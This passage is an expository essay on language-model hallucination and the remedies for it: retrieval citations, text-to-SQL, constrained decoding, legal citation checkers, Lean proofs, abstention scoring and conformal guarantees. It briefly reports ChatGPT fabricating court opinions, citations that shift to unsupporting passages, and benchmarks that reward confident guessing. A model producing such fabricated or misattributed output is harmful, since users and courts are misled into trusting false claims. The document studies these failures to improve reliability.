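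Joren and colleagues tried to teach Mistral 7B to decline by replacing some training answers with "I don't know". When they replaced the answers to questions with insufficient passages, the trained model declined 2.2% of questions on Musique, down from 11.8% before training, and gave more wrong answers.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured unsupported answers more directly, by asking 35 models about things that did not exist in the documents they had received. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, only seven models invented answers to fewer than 10% of these questions, even at their best settings. The lowest rate was 1.2%, for GLM 4.5. With 200,000 tokens, the lowest rate for any model was 10.25%. Larger models did not reliably do better. At the shorter length, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 invented answers to 49.5% of the questions,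 compared with 40% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The models mentioned here date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) found that newer models still often choose a similar but wrong answer. Each model read excerpts from US court opinions that cite an earlier case and had to pick that case's holding, the legal point it decided, from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer. This resembles a search that returns related passages but misses the right one. Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (the older GPT-4o-mini) of those items. Most of the models were small, and Demir used low reasoning settings, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

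### Citations that support a claim

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Software can keep part of this promise by allowing links only to documents in the company's database, so that no link leads to an invented case. But the linked case may still be irrelevant to the sentence beside it. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a US lawyer who told a court they had relied on LexisNexis's assurance and was fined $3,500. The company later claimed only to reduce hallucinations.

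Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded if its citation does not support it. Their example is the true statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, cited to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A reader can expose an invented case by searching for it, but must read a real one to discover that it does not support the claim. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported that Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI tools often produced citations of this kind.

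Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which included a real authority cited for something it does not support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports an earlier test of general research systems, in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

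Whether a source supports a claim can depend on more than the source's wording. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal citation must also fit the jurisdiction, date and court. For example, a sentence can repeat a ruling exactly and still misstate the law in a neighbouring state.

A citation can also support an answer without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that already knows Berlin is Germany's capital and cites a passage because it matches what the model knows. A reader can still use that citation to check the claim, but the answer does not depend on the passage the way a database's answer depends on a record. If the archive corrected Duarte's birth year from 1913 to 1931, a database would return 1931. A model that had learned 1913 in training might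 keep giving that year, even while citing the corrected page.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citation can shift to a passage that does not support its answer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, five passages per question and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still available.

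The citation moved in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions based on other web pages. Removing the four added words restored the original citation, so those words must have caused the change. The test shows how often a superficial match is enough to get a passage cited. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but this overstates what the test can show, because ordinary passages do not contain planted words.

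They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. This training had not made the agents cite more carefully. On most of the question sets, their citations moved about as often as the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse.

### When "not found" means "no"

A company's full price list is complete by design, so if it has no entry for a garden hose, the company does not sell one, and its chatbot can safely answer "no". This reasoning relies on the closed-world assumption, which is valid for the price list but not for the open web. If a web search finds no page about Ana Duarte being convicted of fraud, the right answer is "unknown", because she may never have been convicted or nobody may have published the fact. Like databases, document collections can also be complete for only part of their subject, so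 an archive might support a "no" about marriages in one parish but not about births.

Finding no match justifies answering "no" only if the collection is complete and the search finds every relevant entry. An exact query can find them all, but a similarity search usually cannot. Suppose the price list calls the hose "irrigation tubing" and the software retrieves only the five most similar entries. The hose may not be among them, and then a "no" would be false even though the list is complete.

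The legal tests contain several false negatives of this kind. In the test by Magesh and colleagues, the answer from Westlaw's tool was that the opinion in *Reid v. Fargo* did not mention an earlier case, *Irvine v. The Hesper*, although the court had expressly relied on it. In the test by Afane and colleagues, Lexis+ AI produced lists of states with a given law, and the researchers treated a state's absence from the list as a "no". The list of states that can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits omitted Alabama, which has a statute allowing this.

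The answer key had the same problem. Federal attorneys had spent more than six months compiling it, and the benchmark treated any law missing from their survey as non-existent. STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that the key marked as false. When the researchers read the statutes, they found that 135 of those answers were correct. West Virginia, for example, allows the food stamp deduction, but the attorneys had left it out. Correcting these entries raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores this way, so those may also be somewhat too low.

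STARA missed 69 laws or rules. Some were in statutes that its keyword filters had excluded because of unusual wording. Others were not in the statutes. Some states allow unemployed people to look only for part-time work, but set this out in regulations or official guidance, which STARA did not search. It wrongly answered "no" for those states because their statutes contain no such rule.

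## What restricting or checking the output restores

Retrieval changes what a language model reads, while other methods restrict or check its output. Some allow only entries from a list or database. Others let the model write freely and then check the result against exact records or rules. Each gives an exact guarantee, though usually a narrower one than users might expect.

### Queries written by a model

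In text-to-SQL, a language model translates a question into an SQL query, a database runs it, and the user sees the result. Suppose the archive has the following table, and someone asks "Which surveyors from Porto were born before 1935?", meaning surveyors born in Porto.

| Name | Birthplace | Office | Born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Duarte | Braga | Porto | 1931 |
| Rui Dias | Porto | Lisbon | 1928 |
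| Eva Lopes | Porto | Porto | 1940 |

The model might write this query:

`SELECT name FROM surveyors WHERE office = 'Porto' AND born < 1935`

The database returns Ana Duarte, but the right filter, `birthplace = 'Porto'`, would have returned Rui Dias. Ana Duarte is a real name from the table and the correct result for the query that was run, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the mistake. A user who can read the query might notice it, but many people use such systems because they can't read SQL.

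If a model writes a SQL query that only selects stored values or calculates from them, every value in the result comes from the database. SQL also allows fixed text in a query, so `SELECT '3 August'` would return an invented birthday, and the software has to reject such queries to guarantee that every value comes from the database. If the model invents a column, the database reports an error. This guarantee no longer holds if a model then rewrites the result as prose. SQL's treatment of nulls can also add false rows, even when the filter is right.

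A wrong query also makes the database's "not found" result unreliable. If the model writes `birthplace = 'Oporto'`, using an older English name for Porto, the query returns nothing. That result is correct, since no record contains that word, but the user will probably conclude that the archive has no surveyors from Porto.

BIRD, a leading text-to-SQL benchmark, measures how often such queries succeed. Google Cloud explains that a query counts as correct only if it runs and returns the right data. In mid-2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 led with 80.04%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 with about 70.9%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. The best system still failed on about one question in five, while BIRD lists 92.96% for data engineers and database students.

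These scores are only a rough guide, because the reference answers contain many mistakes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues) found annotation errors in 52.8% of a small BIRD test set and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow benchmark. Correcting the annotations in BIRD's development set changed systems' scores by −7% to +31%. Because the benchmark compares results, a wrong query can also pass if it returns the right answer. If the user had asked for surveyors born after 1935, both filters would have returned Eva Lopes, and the benchmark would have marked the wrong one as correct.

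"From Porto" is ambiguous, and a person would probably ask what the user meant. *BIRD-INTERACT* argues that most real database work needs this kind of exchange, which tests that pair one question with one query leave out.

### Names from a permitted list

Constrained decoding restricts a model's text to a list of permitted answers. Before the model chooses each token, software removes every option that would take the text off the list. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method for names with a system called GENRE, which reads a passage and writes the title of the Wikipedia page that the passage refers to. The permitted titles form a prefix tree, in which titles that begin with the same tokens share a branch until they differ.

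Suppose someone asks who surveyed the harbour in 1958, and the archive permits only the names Ana Duarte, Ana Dias and Rui Dias as answers. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Permitted next tokens | Rescaled probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Ana 60%, Rui 15%, others 25% | Ana, Rui | Ana 80%, Rui 20% |
| Ana | Du 70%, Dias 10%, others 20% | Du, Dias | Du 87.5%, Dias 12.5% |
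| Ana Du | val 80%, arte 5%, others 15% | arte | arte 100% |

Without the tree, the model would most likely have written "Ana Duval", who does not exist. With it, software that always takes the most probable permitted token produces "Ana Duarte". The model gave this name a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 2.1%. It gave Ana Dias 6% and, if "Dias" follows "Rui" 60% of the time, Rui Dias 9%. The software chose the least likely of the three names because it had already selected "Du" when the tree ruled out "Duval".

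GENRE reduces this problem with beam search, which keeps several partial names and compares their total probabilities. In this example it would return Rui Dias. That answer may still be wrong, because the ranking depends on what the model learned, and the person who surveyed the harbour may not be on the list.

Restricting the output to a list guarantees that the answer is an entry on that list. Instructing the model to choose from the list does not, and the models tested by Kisel and colleagues sometimes failed to follow such an instruction. The restriction prevents invented names, but the model can still select the wrong entry, as can a classifier with a fixed list of labels. Rescaling the probabilities can also hide that an answer is doubtful. In the last row of the table, "arte" has a rescaled probability of 100%, although the model originally gave it a low probability. Software that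 flags doubtful answers therefore has to keep the original probabilities.

Restricting the name to a list doesn't restrict the rest of the sentence, so the model can still add that Rui Dias falsified the survey. Developers can instead use a grammar to ensure that a query is valid SQL, but both filters in the Porto example are valid SQL, so this check would allow either.

### Looking up citations and quotations

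Software can also check an answer after the model has written it. This is useful for court filings, because language models often invent case citations, and courts publish their decisions under standard citations that software can look up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, which contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

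In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and does not consider the total large. But the total omits invented citations that nobody noticed because, with some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material.

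A citation checker looks up each cited case in a register. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a checker from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find. The name must match as well as the number, because an invented case could carry the number of a real one. A match shows that the case exists. A missing entry proves that the case is invented only if the register is complete for that court; otherwise it is a reason to look further.

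Even when a cited case exists, somebody still has to read it to judge whether it supports the point for which the filing cites it, as with citations in answers from retrieved documents. Checking the register isn't enough, because it has one entry per case, and a lawyer could cite each case for any number of points, in any wording.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that they had researched with ChatGPT. Charlotin's entry lists ten instances of fabricated case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one false quotation. A register could have caught the fabricated cases, and a search of the cited opinion could have caught a false quotation from a real case, but neither check detects misrepresentation. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had generated those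 too, so a check needs records that the model did not write.

Quotation checks are exact but easy to avoid. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the opposing brief contained invented quotations. The opposing lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Without quotation marks, the sentences no longer claimed to match the opinions word for word, so a text search could not check them.

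Some courts now ask for both kinds of check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a rule change that requires verification that authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". But a real and accurately described case may no longer be good law, which lawyers check with a separate tool called a citator. Hicks also cites tests in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments, and checking a brief's citations cannot reveal a missing argument.

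### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians and attributes much of its appeal to Mathlib, its large library of verified mathematics.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Suppose a proof shows that 12 is even using the theorem that any number divisible by 4 is even. The kernel accepts this step only if the proof also establishes that 12 is divisible by 4. If a language model cites a theorem that doesn't exist, Lean reports an error, much as a search of a legal register would reveal an invented case. If the model cites a real theorem for a conclusion that doesn't follow from it, the kernel rejects the step. A legal register can't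 be used to catch this second kind of error automatically, because it doesn't contain the meaning of each case in a form that a program can apply.

This is strong evidence against the argument from openness. A model can write a proof of any length about any statement it can express, so the output space is unlimited. Yet a sound kernel accepts no false theorem, while constrained decoding closes the output space and still allows wrong names. Lean is more reliable because the proof must contain all the evidence, and the kernel checks that evidence against fixed rules. Guo and Li's limit on lossy memory does not apply because the kernel does not need to store which statements are true.

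### What a checked proof guarantees

Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions it uses. It does not guarantee that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in a paper or press release. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

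In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone typed n < 0 instead of n ≥ 3, the statement would be true because no natural number is below 0. Lean would accept a very short proof, and a careless reader might believe that Lean had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

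The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how to rule out such mistakes. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

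- Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The fourth test matters because the kernel is a program and can contain bugs. Xena mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false proof through. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann proof come with their own formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

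Anyone checking a Lean proof must also look at its axioms, because Lean accepts axioms without proof. A file that declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and that its five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

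### Papers with partial formal versions

A formal proof may cover less than the paper it accompanies. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written about 372 mathematical problems, and it withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

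About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but Xena reports that the three withdrawn papers had none, so Lean never checked their proofs. A complete formal version could not have passed with the faulty step in it. The withdrawals aren't evidence about the papers with code, but for about 38 of the 290 theorems that have it, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered more.

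OpenAI's December 2026 disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture also has a formal part and an informal part. The conjecture stated that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to it in the stricter sense that requires smooth maps. A single counterexample is enough to refute this, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers also claim infinitely many counterexamples. The formal theorem does not cover that claim. The formal proof also takes a different route from the main paper, so it confirms that the conjecture is false but does not confirm the paper's argument.

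### What has no register or checker

These guarantees take a lot of resources even where they are available. Xena describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A mathematician's computer ran out of memory, and the job needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Establishing what a theorem states can also take a lot of human work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

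Most prose has nothing comparable to a kernel or a register. Suppose a model writes this about Duarte:

"Ana Duarte, born in Braga in 1931, was the most careful surveyor in the Porto office, and left because she distrusted its maps."

A database can supply the town and the year, and a prefix tree can ensure the name belongs to a real surveyor. But no register ranks surveyors by how careful they were. The surveyor's reason for leaving might appear in a letter, but a person or another model would have to judge whether the letter supports the claim, and either could misread it. Formalising the sentence would not help much, because someone would have to define "careful" and supply the facts about her departure as axioms. Lean could then check only that the conclusion follows from them.

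Developers could limit the system to claims it can check, but the answer would shrink to "Ana Duarte, born in Braga in 1931, worked in the Porto office". A template filled in from the database could produce that sentence without a language model. If developers keep the longer answer, its verified parts may make the rest seem more reliable than it is, unless the software marks which claims have passed a check.

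## What abstention restores

A database query that returns no rows has completed a lookup and found no match. A language model has no list of facts to search, so its "I don't know" rests on an estimate of whether it can answer correctly. That estimate can be wrong in either direction, so a model may decline a question it would have answered correctly or answer one it should have declined. Abstention can restore a database's "not found" signal only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

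### A circuit that declines by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of this estimate inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They broke its internal activity into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as sports or an unfamiliar name. A group of "can't answer" features became active whenever someone addressed the model as an assistant. Features that respond to familiar people and subjects suppressed this group.

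The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar, so the "can't answer" features stayed on and the model declined to answer. For Michael Jordan, the familiar name suppressed those features and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. It also guessed when they gave it the start of a sentence about Batkin to complete outside a conversation, writing that his sport was pickleball.

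The circuit fails when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it had also declined to name a paper by a less well-known researcher. A database query avoids this mistake because it looks up a specific field, which can be empty even when the database has a row for Karpathy.

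These experiments explain only part of the behaviour. The researchers often had to change features by unusually large amounts to see an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Michael Jordan.

### Confidence targets

Even with a perfect estimate, somebody has to decide how likely an answer must be before the model gives it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this threshold, t, in the instructions for each test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

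p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model does best by answering only if its confidence exceeds t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% confident should decline, because answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. Guessing Ana Duarte's birthday at random would score about −9 on average.

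For t = 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it follows whatever threshold is stated. Evaluators can check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. The model doesn't need to state a probability, which would produce odd sentences such as one giving a birthday with 1/365 certainty.

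### Chow's rule and the price of fewer errors

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the rule in 1957 and analysed its consequences in 1970. Such a machine can reject a smudged letter and leave it to a person. Chow showed that, if every error carries the same penalty and every rejection carries the same smaller penalty, the best policy is to reject a letter whenever the probability of its most likely reading falls below a fixed threshold. Confidence targets apply the same rule to questions, and the penalty for a wrong answer sets the threshold.

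An invented example shows what the threshold does. A calibrated model is given 100 questions. Its best answer has a 95% chance of being right for 40 of them, an 80% chance for another 30, and a 30% chance for the last 30. The table gives the expected results of three policies.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
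| Answer everything | 71 | 29 | 0 | 71 | 42 | −190 |
| Answer above 50% | 62 | 8 | 30 | 62 | 54 | −10 |
| Answer above 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | 20 |

Each policy is best under a different penalty. As the threshold rises, avoiding each error also means losing more right answers. Going from the first policy to the second avoids 21 errors and loses 9 right answers, while going from the second to the third avoids only 6 more errors and loses another 24 right answers. Avoiding the last two errors would mean declining every question.

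Questions at the threshold have a probability t of being answered correctly, so declining them loses t/(1 − t) right answers for each error avoided, which equals the penalty. Declining questions below the threshold loses fewer right answers per error avoided, and declining questions above it loses more.

All this assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model in the example assigned 95% confidence to its 80% answers, it would give them under the strictest policy too, and score −10 instead of 20. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that gave every answer the same 71% confidence would be calibrated on these questions but could only answer all of them or none. Lossy memory can cause a similar problem, because a threshold cannot separate facts from false statements that have the same score.

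### Why most tests reward guessing

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold t is 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that this also holds for models that can search documents, because the grading still rewards a guess when a search fails.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The nine included multiple-choice tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, as well as SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to a program pass automatic tests. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a response that was fair overall but contained a fabrication. Four of the ten used language models for at least some of their grading, and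 these graders may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

A separate hallucination test would not remove the incentive to train models to guess, because guessing would still raise their scores on the other benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the existing benchmarks to adopt explicit penalties for wrong answers. Some exams for people have deducted marks this way, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams and, in the past, the American SAT.

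Stating the penalty in the instructions matters as much as having one. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one may each score best under a different hidden penalty, and developers will argue over which penalty is fair. One model can adapt to all of these penalties if they are stated. The penalty would ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer does in practice, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm differs between users and tasks.

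The scheme is also crude, since it has only three outcomes. If a model answers "sometime in spring" when asked for Duarte's birthday, the answer is true and partly useful, but a grader who expects a date would have to mark it as right, wrong or a refusal.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can use the same scores in training. In his talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala argued that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

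Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, often uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state a confidence q with each answer. Their reward subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given at 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, and one given at 10% confidence loses 0.01. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward for stating confidence q is 2pq − q², which is highest when q = p. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, stating 80% confidence earns 0.64 on average and stating 100% earns 0.60.

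The maximum expected reward is p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right, and it cannot do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models less calibrated, and that their reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

This reward gives software a better confidence score to compare with a threshold, but it does not train a model to abstain, because the expected reward for a guess with honest confidence is p², which is never negative. A reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer trains abstention directly, but it fixes the threshold at 50%.

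Rewards also avoid a weakness of training on fixed examples of "I don't know". When Joren and colleagues added such examples to the training data for questions whose passages lacked enough information, their model declined fewer questions. The examples reflected whether the passages held the answer, not whether the model could give it. A reward depends on the model's own answers, so it can reflect which questions that model gets right.

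### A gate outside the model

Software can also decide whether to withhold an answer, without any retraining. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a gate that blocks poorly supported answers. The gate computes

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

where A is the level of agreement among three answers to the same question, P is how similar the answer stays when the question has different wording, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if S exceeds 0.55.

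Hintsanen tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions. The supplied text answered ten of them. The correct response to the other 40 was to abstain, because the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or because the user demanded a confident answer without evidence.

| Model | No safeguards | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
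| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The figures are the percentage of all questions on which the model hallucinated. With both safeguards, the models handled 96% to 98% of questions correctly, but that range counts correct refusals, so a system that refused everything would score 80%. For the two GPT-4o models, both safeguards together did no better than the instruction alone. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the difference between 6% and 4% is a single question.

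The gate did poorly on contradictory texts, where it let through 70% of the answers from both GPT-4o models. The models had picked one of two conflicting sources and repeated its answer consistently. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for these answers are 0.67 for A, 0.46 for P and 0.26 for C, which together give S = 0.54, just under the threshold. The instruction caught all of these cases for GPT-4o-mini, but it also led both GPT-4o models to decline one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate alone declined none.

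The gate helped more when a model followed the instruction badly. On 100 further questions with no supplied text, where only abstaining counted as correct, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 with the instruction alone and on all 100 with the gate. These questions did not test whether the gate also blocks correct answers given from memory. Without any text C is 0, so such answers need much higher agreement to pass.

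### Conformal factuality

A gate with a hand-picked threshold of 0.55 doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can guarantee one by setting the threshold from checked examples. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this method to long answers. The system removes only the doubtful claims, so it can abstain on part of a question.

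The system splits an answer into claims and scores each one, for example by how often it recurs when the model answers again. It then deletes every claim that does not score above a threshold. To choose the threshold, people check the claims in a set of earlier answers. For each answer, the researchers note the highest score any false claim received, since a threshold at that level would have removed all its false claims.

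With nine checked answers, these highest scores might be, in order:

0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9

To make 80% of new answers free of false claims, the system uses the eighth number, 0.6, as its cutoff. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine earlier ones, the highest false score in its answer is equally likely to take any of ten places in the combined ranking. Only two of those places are above 0.6, so a false claim has a 20% chance of surviving.

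For n checked answers and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With nine answers and α = 5%, this gives position 10, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to delete everything. A 5% error rate needs at least 19 checked answers.

The argument holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or uninformative. Poor scores push the threshold up, so the system deletes more true claims to reach the same error rate. If it deletes every claim, the empty answer counts as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto reported that they could guarantee 80% to 90% correctness on biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems while keeping most of the original text.

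The guarantee is an average over similar questions. Suppose 80% of users ask about famous people and 20% about obscure ones like Duarte. If 5% of the answers about famous people contain a false claim, and 30% of those about obscure people do, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. A system with a 90% correctness guarantee meets it, although anyone who asks about Duarte faces three times the stated risk. The guarantee also no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions from those in the checked set. By contrast, a database query without negation or nulls has a guarantee of source-relative correctness that applies to each answer.

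Later work partly closes this gap. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) developed a version whose guarantee can hold within groups chosen in advance, such as questions on different topics. When the original version would delete too much of an answer, theirs can accept a higher error rate for that answer and report the rate. They also trained the scoring method to keep more true claims. But statisticians have shown that no method can guarantee a useful error rate for every individual question without further assumptions.

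Deleting claims one at a time can also leave an argument with a missing step. Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) address this by recording which claims depend on which others, so that the system keeps a conclusion only if it also keeps the steps that support it.

### How often models guessed in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often current models guess. It has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. At launch, the firm reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

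In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

These rates don't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra answers 59% of questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

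wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

so it leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly. If a model is right on 60% of questions and has a rate of 50%, it is wrong on half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all questions.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The net scores and hallucination rates can be used to estimate what share of all the questions three of the models got right, got wrong or declined to answer.

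| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, which deducts one point for each wrong answer and corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. On these estimates, Opus 5.5 would overtake Carbon if the penalty were less than about 0.6 points. Argon would overtake Carbon if the penalty were more than about 4 points, a target of roughly 80%.

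The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gives no more wrong answers than before. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 20/40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 20 wrong, but the rate becomes 20/30, or 67%. This makes it hard to interpret the increase from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so part of the increase may come from questions that GPT-6 Astra declined and GPT-6.2 Astra answers correctly.

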